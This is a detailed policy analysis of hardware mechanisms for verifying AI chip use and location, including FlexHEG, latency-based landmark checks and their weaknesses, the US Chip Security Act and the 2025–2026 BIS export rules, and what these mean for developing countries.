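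FlexHEG as a whole is still only a design. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had yet fabricated it or tested it against physical attack. Its designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules. Petrie and Aarne had aimed for deployment at scale by 2027, which now looks very unlikely.

Retrofitting existing chips could be faster than developing new ones. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought engineers could design and test one version of a retrofit in under two years and then install it. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, propose separate verification equipment installed in data centres. They judge that states cannot yet verify rules about data-centre computations, but probably could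 after five years of serious effort. They think states can already verify agreements to share AI chips, provided the sender can tolerate the remaining risk of misuse.

FlexHEG's designers had agreements between major powers in mind, on the premise that AI could become as dangerous as nuclear weapons. Checking whether a university still has its GPUs doesn't require such an elaborate system.

### Tampering by the owner

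Confidential computing protects a customer from the company that runs the machine, but a governance scheme must withstand tampering by the chip's owner, who has physical access and plenty of time. Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's protections do not cover sophisticated physical attacks. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists tamper resistance and the owner's privacy among the main unsolved problems.

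How much this matters depends on who might cheat. Ansari argues that for companies and well-funded criminals, protection only needs to make cheating more expensive than compliance. Against a state with specialist laboratories, it should ensure that tampering leaves traces inspectors could find. Such a laboratory might defeat the protection on one chip, but doing the same to thousands would be very expensive. A flaw introduced during design or manufacture is more worrying because it could affect an entire production run.

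Existing attestation therefore helps more against a reseller who swaps or hides chips than against a determined host government. An exporter who distrusts the government will probably also want site visits. Scher and Thiergart argue that such access can often replace technology that isn't ready.

### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari's taxonomy covers 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. It includes both features inside chips and administrative measures such as export controls. Each mechanism gets a rating on a four-point scale, and some appear twice because a simple version is ready sooner than a secure one.

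| Rating | Meaning | Main examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A working prototype or product exists | Physical inspection, cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring, export controls |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Chip registers, customer identity checks, location checks by software, attestation with existing commercial features |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | On-chip metering, proof of how a model was trained, FlexHEG claims, hardware off-switches, attestation that can resist states |
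| Speculative | A concept without a clear way to build it | Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval, networking limits inside chips |

Ansari then rated how well each mechanism would suit domestic regulation, bilateral agreements, multilateral treaties and industry self-regulation. The main finding is that the mechanisms most needed for treaties are the least mature. On-chip metering, proof of training and hardware off-switches all suit a treaty well but still require research. Development might take 18 months to four years, and the spread of the new chips another four, for a total of roughly five and a half to eight years.

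Physical inspection is an exception to this finding because it suits a treaty well and is available now, and chip registers come close. The ratings are based on one researcher's reading of published work, not a survey of engineers, and secret projects may be further along.

The gap matters less for developing countries if the scheme is modest. Inspectors, a register, identity checks and location software could provide the information the export rules call for, and none of these needs fundamental research. Gomes's broader plan includes attestations about training and safety tests, which depend on methods the table lists as immature.

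### Gomes's rules in a university cluster

Gomes proposes three starting rules for governed chips. Training runs above a threshold would produce signed logs of the computing and chips used. The most capable models, roughly those at the current frontier, would be tied to approved running copies so that nobody could secretly duplicate them. Chips would also check in periodically, and those that missed the deadline would lose some capabilities but not shut down at once.

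Suppose a university has 64 GPUs. Half are new governed chips with every feature the rules require. The rest are second-hand A100s, which predate Nvidia's support for confidential computing. Its internet connection sometimes fails for two or three weeks, and power cuts are common.

The logging rule would rarely affect the university. Gomes gives no threshold for it, but notes that the European Union treats 10²³ operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose and 10²⁵ as grounds for presuming systemic risk. If each new chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second and each A100 a third of that, the whole cluster would need about 68 days to reach 10²³ and more than 18 years to reach 10²⁵. Most university projects adapt existing models, which takes far less computation.

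A bad connection would not seriously hinder logging, because the chips could store the records and send them later. The second-hand chips are a bigger problem because they perform a quarter of the work but cannot produce signed records of it. A run of 1.2 × 10²³ operations would therefore appear in the signed logs as 0.9 × 10²³, just under the lower threshold. An inspector would need power records or a visit to find the rest.

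The rule against duplicate copies works badly here. If a developer publishes a frontier model's weights, the university can download them and run any number of copies on its A100s. Only chips that block unapproved copies could prevent this, and the A100s don't. The rule is therefore hard to combine with the open-weight models that Gomes wants developing countries to use. The rule's technical basis is also thin. Gomes cites two research prototypes, TALOS and Keyfort, that prevent cloning of protected programs on ordinary processors. The reported Keyfort test moved programs with up to 16 kilobytes of stored state, while the largest models' weights can reach terabytes, tens of millions of times as much.

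Check-ins could work if the intervals are long enough. A 90-day deadline would allow for a three-week outage, but a weekly one would slow the new chips down every time the connection failed. Power cuts could be worse, depending on the design. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* describes a design in which the allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so a power cut during an internet outage would leave the chips idle until somebody delivered new licences.

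Gomes presents the three rules as a way to create visibility without restricting what people build. But penalizing a missed check-in is enforcement, and the penalty would apply only to governed chips. The old A100s would keep running through every outage, so a university would have good reason to prefer second-hand hardware unless governed chips were cheaper, faster or easier to get. Resale is another complication, because the buyer of a used governed chip might need a new licence before it worked.

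### Older chips without these features

Chips already in use will remain outside any such scheme for years. Gomes accepts this and compares the transition to the phase-out of leaded petrol and ozone-destroying chemicals, in which new products had to meet the standard while old ones gradually disappeared. The speed of the transition depends on how quickly the stock of chips grows.

Suppose no chips are governed at the start. Total computing power then multiplies by *g* each year, a fraction *d* of existing capacity retires each year, and a fraction *f* of new capacity is governed. After *t* years, the governed share is:

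*f* × [1 − ((1 − *d*) / *g*)ᵗ]

One scenario uses Li's estimate that the world's AI computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year. The other two are invented examples of a slower-growing country, where capacity grows by 20% a year and 10% of the old stock retires.

| Scenario | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| World: 2.6-fold growth, no retirements, all new chips governed | 62% | 94% | 99% |
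| Slow-growing country, all new chips governed | 25% | 58% | 76% |
| Slow-growing country, half of new capacity governed | 13% | 29% | 38% |

The governed share of the world's computing power rises quickly because new chips soon provide far more of that power than old ones. A country that expands slowly and buys second-hand takes much longer to make the transition, and its governed share can never exceed the governed share of what it buys. Older, slower chips would make up a larger share of the machines inspectors have to count than of the computing power.

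The transition to chips that can attest began when Nvidia released the Hopper generation, so probably much of the computing power on Nvidia's newer chips already supports attestation. The transition to chips with metering or FlexHEG hasn't begun. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding FlexHEG hardware to all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development. Universities and ministries can keep using chips that are too old for the frontier for years after that.

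## Verifying where a chip is

Location checks can begin before new hardware becomes widespread, because Nvidia's recent data-centre chips already contain the most important requirement, a secret key for proving their identity. Attestation alone can't show whether a chip is in Nairobi or Shanghai. But because the chip's reply takes time to travel, a verifier can time it to work out the farthest away the chip could be.

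### From a delay to a distance

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* gives the fullest account of the method. IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The method uses landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places. In outline:

1. The owner registers the chip at an address.
2. A landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
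4. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.
5. The verifier converts the time into a maximum distance and compares it with the registered address, or with a map of restricted countries.

As in ordinary attestation, the random number prevents anyone from preparing a reply in advance. The owner also cannot use another computer near the landmark to answer in the chip's place, unless somebody has extracted the key. Petrie and colleagues therefore think that better physical protection of the key would make location checks much more trustworthy.

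The conversion in the last step relies on the speed of light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms), two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Let *d* be the distance between chip and landmark in kilometres and *t* the round-trip time in milliseconds. The signal has to travel at least 2*d*, so:

*t* ≥ 2*d* / 200, and therefore *d* ≤ 100*t*

A reply that takes 10 ms means the chip is within 1,000 km. Cable detours, busy routers and the time the chip spends signing all increase *t* and loosen the limit. An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but not nearer. The verifier can send many challenges and keep only the fastest reply, which removes most of the effect of temporary congestion.

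One landmark places the chip within a circle on the map, and several place it in the area where all their circles overlap. Some methods try to narrow this area further than the physical limit allows. *GeoFINDR* (2025), which tests where cloud machines are, describes an early system whose landmarks timed signals to one another and fitted a line relating delay to distance. This gives a smaller area, but it is an estimate that depends on normal network conditions. IAPS cites algorithms with a median error under 10 km where landmarks are plentiful. With the physical limit alone, placing a chip within 50 miles (80 km) would take a reply in 0.8 ms, so the landmark would have to be in or very near the same city as the chip.

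### A chip in Nairobi

Suppose a data centre in Nairobi has registered its chips and the nearest landmark is in Johannesburg, about 2,900 km away. The fastest possible reply would take 29 ms, but real cables run along coasts and through exchanges, so the best reply might take 60 ms. The chip could then be anywhere within 6,000 km of Johannesburg, an area that includes nearly all of Africa south of the Sahara. If a landmark in Nairobi gets a reply in 2 ms, the chip is within 200 km of Nairobi, either in Kenya or just over the Tanzanian border.

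The table sets these two invented cases beside three real routes that IAPS reports. The distances are approximate.

| Route | Distance | Fastest possible reply | Actual or assumed reply | Chip is within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo to Osaka | 400 km | 4 ms | 9.3 ms | 933 km |
| Shanghai to Osaka | 1,360 km | 14 ms | 48.5 ms | 4,848 km |
| Shanghai to Seoul | 870 km | 9 ms | 356 ms | No limit |
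| Nairobi to Johannesburg | 2,900 km | 29 ms | 60 ms (assumed) | 6,000 km |
| Within Nairobi | Under 20 km | Under 0.2 ms | 2 ms (assumed) | 200 km |

The reply between Shanghai and Seoul took slightly longer than one between Bratislava and Seoul, although Bratislava is about nine times as far away. At 100 km per millisecond, a reply time of 356 ms means only that the two places are at most 35,600 km apart. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a reply slower than about 200 ms gives no information about location.

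A loose limit is enough if the verifier only wants to know whether a chip has been smuggled to China. The nearest part of China is roughly 8,300 km from the Johannesburg landmark, so any reply within about 80 ms rules out China, and a reply in 60 ms is comfortably fast enough. IAPS calls this narrower task the anti-smuggling problem. It thinks "several" landmarks would probably be enough for all of Africa, because the continent is so far from the countries that most concern US officials, but expects parts of Southeast Asia to need many more.

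Proving that a chip is in Kenya is much harder, because the 6,000 km circle also includes other countries, such as Sudan, which is under a US arms embargo. A regional body would also want to know which of its members had the chips, and a single distant landmark can't show that. Even a nearby landmark might not be enough. One in Singapore could easily show that a chip in Johor, just across the strait in Malaysia, wasn't in China, but it might not show whether the chip was in Malaysia, Singapore or Indonesia.

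### False alarms

A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip has moved. In IAPS's worked example, the 48.5 ms reply from Shanghai leads officials to investigate because they can't rule out China. They would also investigate a chip that was still in Japan but had a badly routed connection. IAPS traced one packet from Moscow to New York that went through Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, travelling 11,050 km to cover 7,500 km.

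False alarms could be very common. IAPS tested real delay data with a stricter limit, based on the speed of light in a vacuum, and thought that more than half of the chips in permitted places might not be cleared. Suppose a region has 10,000 registered chips, of which 100 are really in China. If half of the other 9,900 fail, officials would have 4,950 false alarms and 100 true ones, so only about 2% of the alarms would be correct. But chips in the same building share a connection, so the false alarms would cluster at a few sites, and one visit could clear thousands of chips. Unless the connection improved, the same sites would fail again at the next check.

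The 50% figure is a rough impression from existing data, not a field trial result. Few tests on GPUs have been published. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia H100 chips, with landmarks running on Google's cloud, but gives no error rates. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) used public measurement servers to narrow down where a rented GPU could be. One of the 169 servers that responded gave a physically impossible reading because its operator had registered the wrong location. The software could discard that reading because it was inconsistent with the others, but a wrong location would be much harder to spot in a region with only two or three landmarks.

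Neither test shows how often the method would wrongly flag an honest data centre operator in Lagos or miss a dishonest one in Shenzhen. Timing replies from known sites in each region would be a fairly cheap way to find out before any law depends on the method.

### How an owner could cheat

Owners might try to speed up replies by renting "dark fibre", unused strands of cable that carry private traffic without the detours and queues of the public internet. IAPS estimates that a line from Kaliningrad to Gdansk, about 100 km, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. Dark fibre can make a chip seem closer than it is if the verification system assumes normal internet delays. The 100*t* limit still holds, because light travels no faster in private fibre than in public fibre.

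Radio and laser links carry signals faster than fibre, at nearly 300 km per millisecond. With a perfect link, a chip in Shanghai could answer Osaka in 9.1 ms, and the fibre formula would put it within 910 km. China is about 950 km from Osaka at its nearest, so the verifier would wrongly clear the chip. A verifier could avoid this by assuming the faster speed and using 150*t*. But the honest chip in Tokyo, which replies in 9.3 ms, would then fail because the verifier could only place it within 1,400 km. IAPS doubts that many owners could build such a link, partly because switching the signal between fibre and radio takes time.

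Adding delay is easier but achieves less. In a 2010 experiment that IAPS cites, Gill and colleagues moved a computer's apparent location by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. That works against systems that estimate a location, but if an owner has to show that a chip isn't in China, extra delay only makes the chip look more suspicious. However, officials may get used to slow replies from a poorly connected country and stop investigating them, which would make that country a good false address for smuggled chips.

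An attacker might also take over the landmarks. IAPS cites work in which controlling a third of them shifted the estimated location by about 700 km.

### Who would host and pay for landmarks

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes putting landmarks in or near major data-centre hubs. This makes sense for finding most chips, but sub-Saharan Africa would get only one or two landmarks, in South Africa, where the cloud companies already are. Countries with few data centres would have the loosest limits on where a chip could be, and the most failed checks if officials wanted proof of the exact country.

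Landmarks are cheap compared with AI chips. IAPS first estimated that several dozen ordinary servers could cover the world, each costing $1,500–3,000 to set up and $2,000–6,500 a year to run, for a total of less than $1 million over several years. It later raised its estimate to between 100 and 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, according to Transformer, or $2.5–12.5 million a year in total. At $25,000 each, one landmark in each of the African Union's 55 member states would cost about $1.4 million a year. The H100 demonstration suggests that renting existing cloud servers could reduce the cost, but only in places that have them.

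Agreeing on who runs the landmarks would be harder. IAPS leaves open who should be responsible for verification, and names chipmakers and agencies such as BIS as candidates. An exporter might not trust a landmark run by the government under inspection, since the operator could report false times. Kenya might be equally unhappy if an American agency used its own server to decide whether Kenyan data centres had passed. A regional body could host landmarks in several member states, time signals between them to catch a false clock or address, and let the exporter place one or two of its own. Universities and internet exchanges already have the buildings and connections to host them.

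A landmark may not be worth buying for a country with a few dozen AI chips in one ministry, because an inspector could count the chips in an afternoon.

### Audits, certificates and satellite signals

Satellite positioning is an alternative to timing a chip's replies and can be accurate to within 3 metres, but its signals often don't reach inside a data centre. They are also easy to fake, and IAPS cites researchers who did so with about $200 of equipment. Locating a chip from its internet address or from nearby mobile masts or wi-fi networks has similar weaknesses.

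An on-site audit gives much better evidence. The inspector can read serial numbers, see whether the machines are running and find older chips that can't respond to a landmark. But an audit covers only one day, and an owner who knows the date can borrow chips from elsewhere to fill the racks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the US bill calls only for "periodic" audits, whereas nuclear inspectors also make unannounced visits. A remote check can run every hour and would show roughly when a chip stopped responding, so inspectors can use remote checks to choose which sites to visit.

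The operator can also certify that it still has all its chips. This costs almost nothing, but its reliability depends on the operator's honesty and fear of punishment. An American cloud company with large sales to protect has more to lose from a false certificate than a shell company that can soon close. Transformer describes smugglers who import chips legally into Malaysia or another third country, relabel them, ship them to China and then dissolve their company.

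### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers are close to requiring some form of verification. Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group of representatives, including Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original text, reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced AI chips and computers containing them. The rule would have covered exports, reexports and in-country transfers, but not chips already abroad that stayed with the same owner for the same use.

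A July 2025 draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), turned this into a menu of four permitted mechanisms:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic certification by a company with its headquarters in the United States, or its subsidiary, provided it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips;
- timed replies to a trusted landmark server;
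- any other method that Commerce decides can verify location "with significant confidence".

Under that draft, Microsoft could certify its own chips in Johor, while a Malaysian operator such as YTL would instead need audits or timed replies. The draft did not mention regional bodies, but it did not say who must carry out an audit, and Commerce could have accepted a regional scheme under the last item.

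The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill on 26 March 2026. A week earlier, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) recounts, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42–0. The committee kept the choice of mechanisms, and Commerce would decide which to require. Rehman compares the deadlines with those of the original bill:

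| Step | Introduced, May 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips need a security mechanism | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Companies must report diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Commerce requires the ones it finds appropriate | Must, within two years of the assessment | May, within two years of the assessment |

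If the March version became law in December 2026, buyers would face the basic requirement by December 2027, and stronger mechanisms might not arrive until December 2030.

The original bill also required mechanisms to verify a chip's location. The committee's March version instead requires them to verify reliably, as far as practicable, whether somebody has illegally diverted a chip "to destinations of concern". This is close to IAPS's anti-smuggling problem, which a handful of landmarks could handle for most of Africa and Latin America. But companies would have to tell BIS whenever a mechanism still can't confirm, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs, that a chip has not gone to such a destination. If Commerce chose timed replies, an honest operator with a slow connection could keep appearing in those reports.

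The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. It also expected BIS to deny more export licences, although the bill's preamble in 2025 had raised the possibility of larger shipments to partner countries.

The bill has since become part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text on 8 December 2026. It contains the Chip Security Act and two other measures on chip exports, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, describe new requirements for businesses to track their chips and report that the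 House could vote that week. As of 9 December, the text still needed to go before the House Rules Committee and then to final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). The requirement was therefore likely to become law, though negotiators may have changed the March deadlines.

### What Nvidia has said it can do

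Nvidia announced a service called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) describes it as a tool for monitoring chips' performance across data centres, which could indicate what country the chips are in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the technology could prevent smuggling. Customers choose whether to use the service, so a smuggler can leave it out. A state-owned data centre that wanted to reassure an exporter could already use it, although the data would go through an American company.

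Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had gone further in private technical discussions about the safeguards, where their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this.

Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection of a private conversation is not strong evidence by itself. It is consistent with the hardware, though. The chips already contain the necessary key, and IAPS thinks a firmware update could add the rest, perhaps in as little as six months. This doesn't show that the checks would be reliable across thousands of buildings with very different connections.

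### Objections to compulsory verification

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its chip-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In July 2025, the association and other industry groups had asked for a full review of feasibility and standards before Congress legislated, and warned that the requirements might cost too much and still fail.

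"Untested" is a largely fair description of timed replies, because few trials have been published. "Infeasible" is harder to defend for the bill as a whole, because Commerce could choose audits, and counting machines in a building is an established practice. The industry's complaint about timing was stronger in 2025. Major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years, so no mechanism that needed new hardware could have been ready in 180 days. The committee later doubled the time, and the July 2025 draft had already made clear that the bill did not direct Commerce to require location hardware.

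Security concerns are about what other functions might be added along with the location check. After Chinese authorities questioned whether Nvidia's chips were safe, the company said that they contain no kill switches or backdoors and argued that both are bad ideas. A location check based on a timed reply requires neither, because the chip only has to sign a number, and the verifier learns the chip's rough distance but not what it is computing. Petrie and colleagues describe an even more private version in which the chip measures its own delay and proves only that it is somewhere permitted.

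Foreign buyers still have reason to be suspicious. The 2025 bill directed Commerce to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could include disabling them. The July draft stated that nothing in it directed Commerce to require a kill switch, but it did not forbid one. Any new service that accepts outside messages also gives attackers another target. Some government data centres avoid outside connections altogether, so an audit would be safer for them than a landmark.

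Nvidia fears that customers who distrust tracked chips will buy from Huawei or another Chinese supplier. Transformer notes that Huawei is still far behind in quality and scale, so few buyers could currently replace a large Nvidia order. A ministry that needs only a few servers for a clinic chatbot has more choice.

Location checks also fail to detect remote rental, one of the easiest ways around export controls. A chip in Johor can answer every challenge in 2 ms while a company in Beijing rents it over the internet. The defence bill would separately make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld.

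## The terms on which AI chips reach developing countries

The second premise of the case for regional verification is that exporters would sell more chips, or offer better terms, to data centres that pass a location check. Otherwise, a data centre in Johor or São Paulo would gain little by passing one. Under Gomes's plan, export authorities would ease restrictions on chips with certified features. The 2025 preamble to the Chip Security Act also raised the possibility of larger shipments to partner countries.

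Whether better verification leads officials to approve more sales depends on why they hold chips back. Suppose an official counts the benefit of a sale as 1 and the harm from a diverted shipment as 20. If the chance of diversion is 10%, the expected harm is 2 and the official refuses. Location checks that cut the chance to 2% reduce the expected harm to 0.4, so the official approves. But if refusing would also win a concession worth 2 in trade talks, the official has reason to refuse even with the checks.

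### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS came closest to offering chips in exchange for security measures in January 2025, when it published the AI Diffusion Rule in the last week of the Biden administration. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, one aim was to give buyers and countries that accepted certain safety and security measures access to the most advanced American models and the large chip clusters needed to train them.

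The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies, such as Germany and Japan, faced few restrictions. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, could get almost nothing. All other countries, including nearly every developing country, were in the middle tier. Each middle-tier country had a quota of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) through 2027.

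A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,824. The quota therefore came to about 50,000 H100s per country.

A country could get more than its quota. If its government made security and export-control commitments to the United States, the quota doubled to about 100,000 H100s. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s needed no licence and did not count towards the quota. A data-centre operator based in a middle-tier country could also apply for approved status, which required strict security, checks on customers and regular reports to BIS. An approved operator could get up to about 320,000 advanced chips over two years, more than six times the quota shared by all unapproved buyers in its country.

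Even this rule treated operators differently by nationality. An operator from a top-tier country could get one approval for many countries, while one from a middle-tier country had to apply for each country separately. But a Malaysian operator reading the rule in early 2025 would have had good reason to think that verification would lead to access to chips.

Most of the rule's requirements were due to start on 15 May 2025, but that week BIS announced that it would not enforce them. Morrison Foerster attributes the decision to the new Trump administration and describes protests from industry and from US partners and allies. BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

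The Diffusion Rule is therefore evidence that American officials were once willing to put such a bargain in writing, but not that they would have kept to it. The same is true of a narrower programme from October 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* offered "quick and reliable" exports to data centres that officials had approved in advance.

### The rule of November 2026

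BIS took eighteen months to issue a replacement, and in the meantime companies disagreed about which requirements still applied. Quartz (2026) describes suspicions that Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence. BIS responded in May 2026 with its guidance on ultimate parents. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) explains that the licence requirement dated from November 2023 and had remained in force.

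The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an "interim final rule", so it already binds exporters, although the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Officials stated in BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

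The timing also suggests that politics played a part. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) notes that the rule came out as President Trump left for China to meet President Xi, and that Trump often makes threats over technology before such meetings. The commerce secretary was also under pressure after reports that the department had ignored chip smuggling. An official under that pressure may want to look strict regardless of the evidence about a particular buyer.

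Under the rule set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, which BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement also covers transfers within these countries, so a Malaysian company needs a licence to sell its chips to another company in Malaysia. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

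A buyer is exempt from this requirement if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. In that case, the supplier must file reports, which Stan describes as monthly.

BIS also introduced a control on data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. China is the main target, but the embargoed countries also include much poorer ones such as Sudan. A shared African data centre would therefore have to monitor how much computing power it provided to Sudanese companies, though few are likely to need 12 million TPP.

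The table converts the threshold into chips, using Nvidia's published speeds, and compares it with the abandoned quota.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips in 12 million TPP | Chips in the old 790 million quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 | 158,000 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 758 | 50,000 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 333 | 22,000 |

With their servers and cooling, 758 H100s draw roughly a megawatt, a tiny fraction of the power planned for a large Malaysian campus. At 400 trillion operations a second each, the chips would need about 380 days to reach 10²⁵ operations, the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. The BIS threshold is high for a small foreign tenant but low for a data-centre company whose business depends on Chinese AI developers. It will also cover fewer chips as chips get faster, unless BIS raises it.

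Operators can't avoid the limit simply by splitting a customer's chips across several data centres. Morrison Foerster expl
ains that BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. Suppose a Malaysian operator rents out 500 H100s in Johor and 400 in Kuala Lumpur to companies with Chinese parents. Each site is below the threshold, but together they provide about 14.2 million TPP. If the sites are linked, the operator needs a licence.

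Renting out chips used to be mostly outside these controls. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this to a 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network was not an export. BIS reaffirmed the opinion in 2014. A Chinese company that could not legally import a chip could therefore often rent the same chip in Malaysia.

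Data centres that already provided more than the threshold to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". An operator may fear losing the next generation of chips more than losing one tenant. Morrison Foerster add that BIS's claims about whether past arrangements of this kind were legal are contestable, so some operators may also have to worry about what they did before November.

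### What verification earns an operator

If Microsoft and the Malaysian group YTL owned neighbouring data centres in Johor, YTL would need a licence for its next shipment of chips and Microsoft would not. This would be true even if YTL's chips responded to every challenge from a nearby landmark server in 2 ms, inspectors visited each month, and no chip had ever gone missing.

A Malaysian or Brazilian operator therefore does not qualify for the exclusion, even with perfect verification. YTL could qualify by selling itself to an American company, but that would increase the dependence that verification should reduce.

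| Buyer of new advanced chips | Licence needed? | What perfect location checks would change |
|---|---|---|
| American cloud company in Johor | No, if the supplier reports | Nothing |
| Malaysian operator in Johor | Yes | They could support its application |
| Brazilian operator in São Paulo | Yes | They could support its application |
| Kenyan operator in Nairobi | Generally no | Nothing now, but they might help keep Kenya off the list |
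| Chinese company's subsidiary in Nairobi | Yes | Little, because the concern is the owner |

Operators can also get chips outside the exclusion by applying for a licence, and an applicant can offer evidence that its earlier chips are where they should be. BIS reviews applications under the data-centre control case by case, so officials can consider this evidence and may well give it weight. Verification could be valuable even if it only made approval faster, because a licence that takes three weeks is much less of a burden than one that takes nine months.

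The prospects for the regional plan depend partly on why BIS preferred nationality to technical evidence. One possible reason is that BIS can fine an American parent company or prosecute its managers, which gives the company a strong incentive to keep control of its chips. If that is the main reason, a regional body with real powers to punish companies in its member states might eventually provide a substitute. But the exclusion also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors. If Washington wants that advantage for its own sake, an inspection system in Malaysia will not end the exclusion.

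Kenya and Nigeria are in a different position from Malaysia. The rule formally ended the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement and restored the older one, which covers certain groups of countries, including Egypt and Pakistan. Kenya and Nigeria are not in those groups, so their location alone generally does not trigger a licence requirement. If a Kenyan company doesn't need a licence, verification can't help it get permission to buy chips. The company is more likely to be held back by the price of the chips or the electricity to run them.

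Chip verification might still protect Kenya from future restrictions. BIS intends to watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. It could also put individual companies on the Entity List, which would cut them off from many American goods. A government with good records of its chips could answer an accusation quickly. For many African countries, this protection is probably a better reason to verify than the hope of more chips next year.

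For a data centre that rents to foreigners, proof of who uses the chips is more useful than proof of where they are. The operator in Johor and Kuala Lumpur would pass every location check and still exceed the threshold. It needs records of each customer's parent company and how much computing power that customer can use.

The workload also matters in one case, because BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. A Chinese shopping company could therefore rent thousands of chips for recommendations, then use some of them to train a language model. A landmark server wouldn't detect this. Attestation of the customer's software might, but Ansari found that proving what an ordinary customer is doing still needs research.

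### Two cases of access with conditions

The United States has made chip sales conditional on checks, even for China. In January 2026 it published conditions for licensing some advanced chips to Chinese buyers (Federal Register, 2026). The buyer had to screen its customers rigorously and prevent unauthorised remote access. An independent laboratory had to examine every shipment before it left the United States and confirm that the chips had the technical capabilities described in the application. The exporter also had to list remote users in China and several other countries.

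This supports the premise to some extent, since buyers in China, the country that worries Washington most, could get chips if they accepted checks but not otherwise. But the conditions also capped total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the amount shipped to customers in the United States, and verification could not raise that cap. The laboratory's work also differed from location verification, because it examined what a chip could do before export rather than where it went afterwards.

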